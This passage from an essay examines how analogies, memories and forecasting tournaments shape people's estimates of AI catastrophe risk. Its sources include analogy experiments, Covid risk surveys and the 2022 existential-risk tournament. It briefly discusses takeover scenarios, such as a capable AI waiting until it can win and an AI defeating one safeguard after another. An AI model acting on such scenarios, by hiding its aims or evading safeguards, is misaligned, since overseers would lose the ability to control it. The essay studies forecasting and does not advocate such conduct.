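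Separating false alarms from dangers that people averted can change the base rate a lot. Suppose that 5 of 100 alarms came true, which suggests a base rate of 5%. If people prevented the harm in 35 of the other 95 cases, the danger was real in 40% of cases. The 5% figure is right for a forecaster who expects people to respond to AI as they did to past warnings, but it isn't a reason not to respond, because more of the alarms would have come true if people hadn't responded.

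Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to do this sorting for a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency. They examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms over health or the environment, and judged only four to be clear false alarms. Many of the others were real risks or remained unresolved. The result suggests that people's lists of failed alarms need checking, but it applies only loosely to predictions of the end of the world, because the cases were mostly warnings about particular products and pollutants, which scientists could study directly.

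Kapoor and Narayanan use past alarms about digital technology to argue against drastic restrictions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. The American government also tried to limit encryption because criminals might use it, but encryption later made online banking possible. Their history also includes dynamite, however, which terrorists did use. A poor record of predicting harm can include missed dangers as well as false alarms. Kapoor and Narayanan note that forecasts of imminent election manipulation by AI have not come true, while the mental health problems linked to flattering chatbots surprised most observers.

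Alexander's counterexample is COVID-19. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen divided commentators into "growthers", who extrapolated the rising case numbers, and "base-raters", who thought that very bad outcomes are rare. He described the base-raters as more persuaded by their own experience. Cowen wasn't sure who was right, but said that his concerns were rising, "as someone who has studied exponential growth rates for economies". He was connecting his own leaning to his field, which is unusually direct evidence for the selection link, although it comes from one person and concerns a pandemic rather than AI. The growthers turned out to be right. Alexander accepts that someone could reply with a false alarm, such as the one over Halley's Comet, and says his point is only that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent.

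Alarms about extinction are subject to the same selection effect as dangerous inventions, since nobody would be left to record an alarm that came true. Some philosophers conclude that we can't infer anything about the danger from a record of false alarms, because survivors would see such a record at any level of risk. Others argue that survival can still be evidence of low risk. They compare survivors to a prisoner who lives through a firing squad because every shot missed. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen weren't trying to hit.

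The dispute over whether survival counts as evidence may matter less than it seems, because a short run of survivals is at best weak evidence about small risks, as with the inventions. If humanity had lived through 20 serious alarms, people who count survival as evidence should favour a 0.1% chance of extinction per alarm over a 5% chance by less than three to one, and people who don't should favour neither.

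Disasters that kill many people but not everyone are mostly free of this problem, since survivors can record them. The fact that no invention has yet killed a tenth of humanity in a single catastrophe is therefore better evidence of safety than the absence of extinctions. This evidence applies to AI only if AI disasters would come in a range of sizes, as wars and epidemics do. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable AI to act only once it can win. If they are right, there may be no medium-sized disasters beforehand.

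## What experiments and life histories show about choosing comparisons

Most people who have been to school know something about evolution, electricity and nuclear weapons, but when asked about AI, they can use only the cases that come to mind. Psychologists were studying how people recall past cases, often using puzzles, long before people were asked to estimate p(doom).

### Which cases come to mind

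Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, asked undergraduates how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their way, and weaker rays would harm neither. One answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions, so that they add up only at the tumour.

Some students had first read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads would go off under a large force, so he split his army into small groups that took different roads and arrived at the same time. The two problems have structural similarity, meaning their causes and constraints fit together in the same way. They have little surface similarity, or shared subject matter, because one is about soldiers and the other about a patient.

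In one experiment, 27 students memorised the fortress story and two unrelated stories before they saw the medical problem. Gick and Holyoak told 12 of them that one of the stories might help, and 11 of the 12 (92%) thought of the converging rays. Only 3 of the 15 students without a hint (20%) did so, and probably just one of them had noticed the connection. Both groups remembered the story about equally well. The students without a hint were much like Seymour Fox, who knew how long textbook projects took but didn't think of them until Kahneman asked.

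The groups were small, but other researchers have found much the same. In *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, Bauernschmidt repeated the experiment, and students who read the story without a hint did no better than students who read no story. In 1986 Spencer and Weisberg found no benefit from the story once a delay or a change of setting separated it from the problem. Christensen and Schunn (2005), however, found that people who were already stuck on a puzzle did better after coming across a useful clue, even though nobody had told them it was one. Forecasters who have worried about AI for years may be in a similar position when they read about an event such as the Comet crashes. But when Gick and Holyoak showed students the medical problem before the fortress story, those students were no more likely to notice the connection.

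Surface similarity makes people much more likely to apply an earlier example to a new problem. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics or programming often use one worked example to solve another problem, but that people are much less likely to carry over a solution from a dissimilar-looking problem in another field. In a 1987 study by Mark Keane, 88% of participants thought of an earlier story unprompted when it was about a surgeon who treated a tumour with rays, compared with 12% when it was about a general.

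For the selection link, this means knowing about a case isn't enough. A biologist could spend a career on invasive species and never think of them when someone mentions AI, because a chatbot looks like software and nothing like a rat on an island. Surface similarity should therefore lead people in most professions to computers, robots and films about them, and only some people to cases from their own work. Yampolskiy's comparison with software bugs is weak evidence that his career influenced him. He is a computer scientist, but AI is also a computer program, so surface similarity could explain the comparison too. Someone like Irene, who thinks of failed banks, would be better evidence that careers matter.

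### Whether a comparison changes the answer

In another of Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 143 students worked from booklets. Of those who read the fortress story and got a hint to use it, 76% proposed converging rays, compared with 8% of those who read no story. A third group read about a general who split up his army in the same way to solve a different problem, how to put on an impressive parade. Of that group, 49% proposed the rays. So a comparison can affect people's answers even when it fits badly.

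Comparisons can also crowd out other ideas. Students who had read about the fortress proposed an average of 1.2 other treatments, while students who had read no story proposed 2.1. This can do harm when the comparison is a poor one. In a further experiment, students devised their own plans for the general, and 24 of them suggested sending small groups down one road in succession. Ten of those 24 went on to suggest spreading the rays out over time, which would damage the healthy tissue as much as the tumour. Only 3 of the other 21 students made this mistake.

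Unlike puzzles, decisions about war usually have no obvious right answer. In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), Thomas Gilovich asked political science students what the United States should do about an invented crisis in which an aggressive country threatened a small democratic neighbour. Some students read a version with reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read about refugees in small boats and a briefing in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War. These details were irrelevant to the decision, but students who read the Second World War version recommended stronger intervention.

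This supports the effect link, because Gilovich, not the students, chose the reminders. The students who recommended more intervention didn't rate the crisis as any more similar to the Second World War than the others did, so they seem not to have noticed the reminders' influence. If the same is true of AI forecasters, asking them which comparisons they used will miss some that influenced their forecasts.

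Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky made an even smaller change in 2011. They gave people one of two versions of a short report on rising crime in an invented city. One version called crime a "beast" and the other called it a "virus". In one of their experiments, 71% of those who read the "beast" version wanted tougher enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read the "virus" version. Few mentioned the metaphor when explaining their answers.

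In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues tried to repeat this result with four versions of the experiment, including one group that read a report with no metaphor, and found that the metaphors had no effect. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about crime had changed, and they found an effect again after updating the list of answers. The effect is not very robust if it depends on the list of answers. Still, the experiment tested a single word, and people who compare AI with evolution usually give a whole argument.

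Neither Gilovich nor Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked for a probability. A reminder of the Second World War could make someone more willing to fight without changing how likely they think an invasion is. Similarly, a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons could persuade someone to support a treaty but leave their p(doom) unchanged.

### Experiences people did not choose

A career or a depression can last for years, compared with a few minutes for a reminder in an experiment. In 2011 the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used surveys of American households from 1960 to 2007 to study the effects of living through poor markets. People who had experienced low stock returns were less willing to take financial risks and less likely to own shares, and they expected lower future returns. Recent years had more influence than distant ones, but the effect of early experience faded slowly.

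People don't choose how old they are when a crash happens, so this design avoids a problem that a study of careers would have. A nervous person might choose to become a safety inspector, and their nervousness would then explain both the career and the pessimism. Malmendier and Nagel also compared people of different ages in the same year, so news that affected everybody equally can't explain their result. However, they did not observe which comparisons people made, so their study connects personal history to an estimate without showing whether anyone was thinking of the 1929 crash.

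Market experience also seems to have a rather narrow influence. Malmendier has since reported that experience of the bond market doesn't affect what people expect from stocks. If experience doesn't carry over even from bonds to stocks, it is hard to see how twenty years in banking would affect a forecast about AI.

Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2025) present evidence in *Imagining the Future* that experience can carry over much further. In three surveys during 2020, they asked 4,525 Americans how many out of 1,000 people who caught Covid would die. The best scientific estimate at the time was about 0.7%. The median answer was 3.3%, the average was 8.6%, and the middle half of answers ran from 1.2% to 11%.

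People who had recently been in hospital for something other than Covid gave an average estimate of 11.8%, compared with 7.9% for everyone else. Yet a broken leg, for example, is not evidence of how deadly a new virus is to the general population. People who had been seriously ill or injured earlier in life also gave higher estimates. Those who had experienced hardships less related to their own health, such as poverty, military service or the death of a loved one, gave slightly lower ones.

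Older people were less worried about Covid than younger people, although it was far more dangerous to them. Respondents aged 18 to 30 estimated their own risk of dying if infected at 8% on average, when the actual risk was about 0.01%. The oldest group, aged 69 and over, estimated theirs at 3.6%, when it was about 4.7%.

The survey's respondents also estimated how many Americans have red hair. The third with the highest estimates put Covid's death rate at 12.2%, and the third with the lowest put it at 7.0%. People have no apparent motive to exaggerate the number of redheads, so wishes and politics probably don't explain this difference. Some of the disagreement about AI might likewise come from how people judge rare events in general, which researchers could detect only by asking about other subjects too.

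These are correlations, and the effects of hardship are small. Bordalo and colleagues' main statistical model includes all these experiences along with age, income, education and the redhead question. It explains about 13% of the variation in estimates, so most of the disagreement about Covid came from something else.

### How memory could shape an estimate

Bordalo and colleagues explain these results with a model in which people judge a new risk by imagining it, using whatever memories the question brings up. A memory is more likely to come up if it resembles the event. Let S(e) be the similarity between an experience e and the event. The probability of recalling e is its share of the total similarity of all the person's experiences:

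r(e) = S(e) / Σ S(u)

Each memory then makes the event easier or harder to imagine. Let σ(e) be the probability that someone who has recalled e manages to imagine the event, which is higher for more similar experiences. The person's estimate from experience is the average

E = Σ r(e)σ(e)

This has the same form as the weighted average of base rates, P = Σ wᵢpᵢ, except that the weights come from what a person happens to recall. Some people will instead remember a statistic, π. If a share θ of people rely on experience and the rest repeat the statistic, the average estimate is

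(1 − θ)π + θE

Suppose a woman has two relevant memories. Her uncle died of pneumonia, which has a similarity of 0.6 to a Covid death and lets her imagine one with a probability of 10%. She also lost her job, which has a similarity of 0.2 and doesn't help her imagine a Covid death. She recalls her uncle with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75%, so her estimate is 7.5%. If she had been through four more hardships like the job loss, the total similarity would be 1.6. She would recall her uncle only 37.5% of the time, and her estimate would fall to 3.75%.

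Bordalo and colleagues call this interference, and they think it explains why older people were calmer. Older people have many memories of hardships that have little to do with Covid, and these make it harder to recall the few that make a Covid death easy to imagine. In general, a new experience raises a person's estimate only if it makes the event easier to imagine than their existing memories do on average.

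Interference could affect forecasts of AI too. It would lead a historian who remembers dozens of old scares to a lower estimate, as would Freitas-Groff's formula for dangerous inventions, but interference would have this effect even if the extra memories were irrelevant as evidence.

The Covid surveys came before the model, so they were not a fair test of it. In May 2023, Bordalo and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 3,000 people estimated their chance of suffering significantly from a major cyberattack in the next five years. Before giving their estimates, people in three randomly chosen groups answered questions about a bad experience, if they had had it. One group wrote about identity theft or a data breach, another about money troubles, and the third about losing a loved one to illness. A control group skipped this step.

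Reminding participants of identity theft raised their estimates by 0.15 standard deviations, and reminding them of money troubles raised them by 0.14. Reminding them of a death had no clear effect overall. A shift of 0.15 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a bell-shaped spread of opinion to about the 56th percentile. Because the reminders were randomly assigned, the two increases are real effects of a comparison on a probability, but they are much smaller than the disagreement among participants.

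People who saw the death as relatively similar to a cyberattack did raise their estimates after the reminder, by 0.22 standard deviations. Bordalo and colleagues take this as support for their model. But they asked about similarity only after people had given their estimates, so those who gave high estimates might have looked for resemblances to justify them, which is the rationalisation link. The evidence for interference between memories was weak in the full sample and clear only among people who had given high answers to an unrelated question about snowy cities.

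In a later experiment, reported in *The Psychology of Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues reminded Dutch survey respondents of their own money or health troubles. The reminders changed respondents' forecasts of inflation and house prices, so the effect extends beyond personal dangers.

### Leaders and the wars they knew

The participants in these experiments had little reason to think hard, unlike leaders deciding whether to go to war. Historians have records of what such leaders said.

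In 1976 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders learn most from events they experienced firsthand, particularly early in adult life, and from events with large consequences for their country. They then apply the lessons too widely, because they remember what happened better than they understand why. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, for example, President Truman thought of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria, where aggressors had met little resistance in the 1930s.

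Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines the American decisions in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops. Secretary of State Dean Rusk relied heavily on comparisons with the Korean War, when he had been in charge of the State Department's Far Eastern affairs. His deputy, George Ball, who had worked as a lawyer for the French government in the 1950s, warned that the United States would repeat the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Both men knew about both wars, but each stressed the one he had been closer to, as the selection link would suggest.

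Historians had suspected that officials used such comparisons only to justify decisions they had already made. Khong replied that officials used them in private as well as in public. He also argued that the comparison with Korea explains why they chose to increase the bombing gradually. China had entered the Korean War when American troops approached its border, and officials feared that a heavier attack on North Vietnam would bring it in again. If they had picked the comparison afterwards to justify going to war, they wouldn't have needed one that matched the details of the plan so well.

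That is some of the best evidence against a pure rationalisation account, but it concerns only a few men. Ball may have recalled the French defeat because he already opposed the war. Other people with French experience might have drawn a different lesson, and historians can't test what a different under-secretary would have argued in 1965.

### Asking for more than one comparison

In *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2004) suspect that people without a set procedure stop looking once they find one comparison that supports their forecast. They give the example of an oil refinery in Maine, which the US Environmental Protection Agency approved after comparing the site with Milford Haven, a port in Wales. That port hadn't operated long enough to show that it was safe, and in 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near it and spilled about 70,000 tonnes of oil.

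Green and Armstrong's remedy was to have experts list as many similar cases as they could, rate each one's similarity from 0 to 10, and match its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new case. An administrator then used the outcome matched to the highest-rated case as the forecast. They tried this on eight real conflicts, most of them disguised, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam.

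Guessing at random would have been right 28% of the time. Experts using unaided judgement were right in 32% of forecasts, and experts using structured analogies were right in 46%. Experts who thought of at least two cases and had direct experience of the most similar one did best, and were right 60% of the time. Both the working paper and the published version, *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007), give this last figure.

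The 60% comes from only 23 forecasts, and Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random. People who can think of two cases from their own life may know more about conflicts. But experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less, so knowing the particular case well, rather than general experience, seemed to help.

On 22 occasions, an expert's forecast contradicted the outcome of the cases they had just listed. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, whereas the administrator's rule would have been right 45% of the time. So the effect link can fail even when people have written down a comparison and rated it. A forecaster who says that AI is like nuclear weapons may have reached their estimate in some other way.

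Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that a wider reference class gave better forecasts for private-equity investments than a few deals the decision maker already knew. Knowing one deal in detail seemed to make its success feel more likely. Lovallo had instead expected investors to be better at judging deals they had researched exhaustively, according to Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*.

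Lovallo and colleagues also forecast film revenues by asking people how similar a new film looked to earlier ones, and these forecasts were better than those from standard regression models. In the McKinsey interview *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Lovallo says that people saw only a poster and a line or two of description, and compared each film with 40 others. He offered the method to the head of a film studio, who normally used one comparison and never more than two. The studio head declined because he didn't want evidence that he should have picked different films.

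These results seem to conflict with one of Green and Armstrong's. When they combined all of an expert's cases instead of using only the most similar one, accuracy fell from 46% to about 40%. This may be because their experts supplied only about two cases per forecast, so one poor match could badly distort the result, whereas it would hardly matter among 40 films. Most people forecasting AI also have closer to two cases than 40.

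Lovallo also recommends that everyone agree on the reference class before seeing what it implies, so that nobody can rationalise by adjusting the cases afterwards. A company planning a factory can do this easily. It is harder for AI forecasters, because most of them already know that comparing AI to mammoths gives a high estimate and comparing it to Y2K gives a low one.

### A talk about AI

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments collected from colleagues, and the audience also asked questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compare the probabilities people gave, before and after the event, to AI causing extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, assuming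 that companies develop it largely unimpeded.

About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one range. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range.

People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, and the average rise was 12 percentage points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. This could be interference, with newcomers having fewer competing comparisons to recall. It could equally be that the experts had already heard Soares's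 arguments and taken them into account.

Before the talk, people who knew a lot about the subject gave much the same estimates as people who knew little. Kestin and Soares also found no significant differences between academics and others, though only 25 of the 89 were academics. These results are mild evidence against a strong effect of background. But everyone there had chosen to attend a talk about the end of humanity, so they were probably more alike than academics and other people usually are.

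The survey found a change in p(doom) after an hour of argument, but it doesn't show that a comparison caused the change. It had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Soares also co-wrote the study. Even if the talk changed people's minds, the book's comparison with evolution was at most one part of the talk.

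To test whether the choice of comparison changes people's AI forecasts, researchers could randomly assign people to hear one of two versions of a talk, identical except that one uses human evolution as the comparison and the other uses dog breeding. Both groups would then estimate the probability of the same outcome by the same date. This is practical, since researchers have already randomised what AI experts read before giving estimates. They could also ask again a month later, because a difference that disappears by then can't explain why LeCun and Yudkowsky have disagreed for years.

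### From wars, markets and disease to AI

Bordalo and colleagues list the arrival of AI among the new shocks that people have to judge with little direct experience. Their model suggests that personal history should matter more for AI than it did for Covid. In 2020 people could repeat a published death rate instead of relying on their memories, but AI catastrophe has no measured rate, so θ, the share relying on experience, should be higher. People can still repeat somebody else's p(doom), though, and then the estimate depends on whom they listen to.

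Reminders should matter less for people who think about AI professionally, because in the model a reminder has an effect only if the person would otherwise not have thought of the experience. Yudkowsky, for example, already thinks of evolution without being reminded. The experiments may therefore be better evidence about members of the public answering a survey than about the well-known forecasters whose estimates differ most.

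The small size of the effects is a bigger problem. People who had recently stayed in hospital gave Covid estimates about 1.5 times as high as those who hadn't. Seventeen such factors, all pointing the same way, would be needed to produce the thousandfold gap between LeCun's estimate and Hubinger's. Even that combination is unlikely, because memories interfere with one another. Long careers and deeply held comparisons could have much larger effects than a hospital stay, but these studies don't show this.

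The remedies apply less well to AI forecasts than the memory effects do. Green and Armstrong could recommend structured analogies because they knew how the eight conflicts had ended, and Lovallo could check his forecasts against ticket sales. Nobody can check comparisons for AI catastrophe against known outcomes, so we can't tell whether direct experience of a field such as nuclear policy makes a forecaster more accurate or only more confident.

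Lovallo is optimistic about finding reference classes for new things. He says in the interview that he has never met a problem for which he couldn't find one, and that it just takes a little abstraction. *The Outside View's Domain* uses an argument from Plato's *Phaedo* to show how abstraction can mislead. Socrates observes that waking comes from sleeping and sleeping from waking. Life and death are also opposites, so he concludes that the living must come from the dead, and that our souls therefore exist in the underworld. He knew of many cases of people waking up, but he couldn't use them to establish whether death belonged in the same class.

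## Forecasting tournaments and the reasons forecasters gave

In most of the experiments on comparisons, psychologists chose the reminders. In a forecasting tournament, people choose their own comparisons and write down a probability with their reasons. Their answers are weaker evidence about cause and effect, but they concern AI catastrophe rather than Covid or an invented crisis.

### The 2022 tournament

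The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), 80 experts and 89 superforecasters took part. Superforecasters are generalists with top records on short-term questions, mostly about geopolitics. The experts included AI researchers, graduate students in synthetic biology and people who study existential risk at think tanks.

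The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters. The organisers then combined these into mixed teams, and finally showed each team the arguments of another team. They rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, so participants had a reason to try to change each other's minds.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. At least two of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%, closer to the superforecasters' median than to that of their own group.

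Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for other extinction risks, including nuclear war and disease, though the difference was largest for AI. Experts put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. Part of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from how people judge extreme events in general, as with the Covid respondents who overestimated the number of redheads. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, warns in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. All of these figures could therefore be too high or too low.

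The groups' track records aren't a reason to believe one group over another either. The groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Some readers thought the participants hadn't engaged enough with the arguments about AI extinction. Scott Alexander suspected that many of them had barely encountered those arguments before, and that a few months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little. Peter McCluskey, a participant who was worried about AI, said he had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where AI risk is a popular subject, that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI progress was mostly hype. He was unprepared to argue with them.

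### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute tested these explanations in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), gives the full account. The journal *Risk Analysis* published their article on the project, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

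The organisers recruited 22 people, 11 sceptical about AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts, who had all put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Most of the concerned group came through the staff of Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, and the wider effective altruism community, where many people consider AI risk a priority.

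The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics read essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts, including one from Google DeepMind. Everyone debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. On these calls, they had to summarise each other's views before looking for questions that might bring their views closer.

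Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe very narrowly, as human extinction or a collapse beginning before 2100 that keeps either the world's population below one million or its yearly output below $1 trillion (it was about $100 trillion in 2022) for at least a million years. A permanent AI takeover that people and the economy survived wouldn't count. One reader who expects an AI takeover estimated that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes that might follow a takeover.

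At the start, the median concerned participant put this outcome at 25% and the median sceptic at 0.10%. Eight weeks later the medians were 20% and 0.12%, so the ratio between them had fallen from 250 to about 170.

The gap narrowed but didn't close when Rosenberg and colleagues used a broader definition, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The medians were then 32% and 1%.

The debate explained little of even this small movement. Among the concerned participants, six lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typo.

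Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. In a closing survey, each camp listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other camp had written about itself. Seven sceptics and six concerned participants said they were satisfied with the other group. However, some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument well without appreciating its strength.

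People also fail to agree on subjects other than AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Slow change and more capable species

Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. Concerned participants started instead from the large mammals that died out after a more intelligent species, humans, reached them. The comparisons with past technologies and with mammoths thus appear again, this time from people who also gave probabilities.

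The sceptics gave several examples of slow change. One, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call by the alias Blake, said that people often predict that an old technology will disappear and underestimate how attached its users are, and also cited Y2K as a warning about theories of doom. Others pointed to self-driving cars, where many unusual situations held up progress after the basic driving worked.

Two sceptics connected their views to their own experience. Ash doubted that AI could kill everyone without great advances in robotics, "maybe because I'm too aware of the foibles of machines" and of how hard it is to keep them running. Gus had discussed thought experiments at college long enough to conclude that they deserve great suspicion, and applied this to the theoretical case for AI risk. These remarks support the selection link, as Tyler Cowen's remark about growth rates did. However, Gus's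 experience shaped a view about what counts as evidence rather than supplying a comparison.

Participants outside the concerned camp also argued from biology. Ash said that violence is risky and costs energy, so predators are careful about what they attack and when. Blake asked who would go to the trouble of hunting down every cockroach on Earth. In that comparison, humans are the cockroaches, and they survive because exterminating them is too much trouble. Concerned participants replied, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that extinction could be a side effect.

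One concerned participant lowered their estimate during the project and said this was because they better understood how often other species had died out after humans arose, which made the base rate look less alarming. This is the project's most direct evidence for the effect link, because someone who had chosen the comparison only to justify a number would have had no need to change the number. But it is one person's own explanation, and nobody else among the 22 reported a change of this kind.

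Forecasts of economic growth give a rough test of how much the assumption of slow change influenced participants. They estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, roughly twice as fast as in its best years on record. The median was 43% among concerned participants and 2% among sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower chance than every concerned participant.

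Participants then estimated the risk of catastrophe if such growth happened. The median sceptic's answer was 0.5%, about five times the original figure, while the median concerned participant's was 26%. These estimates still differ by a factor of about 50, which suggests that expecting slow change was not the main reason for the sceptics' low estimates.

This test is imperfect because explosive growth could be a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI. Of the 22 participants, ten thought explosive growth would mean more risk, eight thought less, and four thought it would make no difference. Still, the test suggests that the sceptics had reasons for their estimates besides the pace of past change.

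### Which claim is extraordinary

Lohn took his example of two camps from this project, in which each camp thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. Sceptics found it extraordinary to claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned camp found it stranger to expect humans to keep surviving alongside something more intelligent than they are. Each camp's starting point sets a default, and anyone who disagrees with it has to provide the evidence.

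The same difference appeared in how participants combined probabilities. A concerned participant called Teshi observed that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities. Teshi and others in the concerned camp instead multiplied the probabilities of the things that must go right for humanity to survive. Multiplying several numbers below 1 gives a small answer, so the sceptics found extinction unlikely and the concerned camp found survival unlikely.

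Suppose there are three safeguards, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing. If all three must fail before a catastrophe happens, its probability is

0.1³ = 0.1%

If any single failure is enough, the probability is

1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%

These results are very close to the camps' starting medians of 0.10% and 25%, although both calculations use the same three safeguards and the same chance of failure. The inputs are invented, but they show how two people could agree about every part of a system and still give estimates of the whole system's risk of failure that differ 270-fold. They differ on whether AI is more like an airliner with backup systems or a space probe that one fault can destroy.

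The sceptics' calculation also depends on the failures being independent. If the first safeguard has a 10% chance of failing, but each of the others then has an 80% chance of failing, the probability that all three fail is 6.4% instead of 0.1%. An AI clever enough to defeat one safeguard might well defeat the next. The concerned camp's calculation can also be wrong, if people would notice the first failure and repair it before it did lasting harm.

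Concerned participants were generally more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. Stella, a concerned participant, put the sceptics' objection in terms of reference classes, saying that long arguments that use vague concepts such as "intelligence" and have no direct evidence have often turned out to be wrong. This reference class consists of past arguments rather than species or machines, so a sceptic could reject every comparison between AI and the natural world and still have an outside view.

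### Disagreement inside each camp

The starting points can't explain why people who shared one disagreed. By the end of the project, the sceptics' estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2%, a factor of 20,000, which is more than a hundred times the ratio between the two camps' medians. The concerned participants' estimates ranged from 2.4% to 55%, a factor of 23.

Ratios make differences between tiny probabilities look large, and a sceptic who writes 0.0001% may mean little more than "practically never". In percentage points, the sceptics were all within two points of each other, while the concerned participants were spread over more than 50 points, which is wider than the 20-point gap between the medians. The most worried sceptic, at 2%, was close to the least worried concerned participant, at 2.4%.

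Knowing that someone belongs to the camp that talks about mammoths would help a good deal in guessing their estimate, but would leave a lot unexplained. For example, they might think AI will care about people a little, or they might expect governments to step in. Members of the same camp also disagreed about whether particular events would be good or bad news.

### What the camps shared

The camps agreed that AI would become very capable. They defined powerful AI as AI that outperforms humans at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

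The concerned and sceptical camps disagreed about what would happen next. Participants gave the year, if any, by which they expected AI to have replaced humans as the main force determining the future. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned camp and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". Sceptics argued that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that societies might decide not to use powerful AI widely. They put a 20% chance on powerful AI arriving by 2100 but not being widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned camp.

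At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These were extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. The median estimate of the chance that at least one would happen was 40% among concerned participants and 30% among sceptics. Most of the remaining difference between the groups was about timing.

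| When a bad outcome from AI happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because the figures are medians. The sceptics' pattern fits the view that the world changes slowly, since slow change delays a disaster without ruling it out. Measuring p(doom) only up to 2100 makes people with this view look almost unconcerned. But Gus said that for the sceptics "a 1% risk is a high risk", and other sceptics objected to the suggestion that they weren't worried.

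The agreement is limited because the broader question combines extinction with much milder outcomes. The camps still disagreed widely about extinction itself. The median probability that AI would intentionally cause it by 2100 was 12% in the concerned camp and 0.02% among sceptics. But the sceptics were more pessimistic about a large fall in well-being caused by people misusing AI, at 4% compared with 2% for the concerned camp.

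### How to score a crux

The project's main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's estimate or narrow a disagreement. Almost all had to resolve by 2030, so that people could learn from the answers in time. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how high they would put the risk of catastrophe if the event happened.

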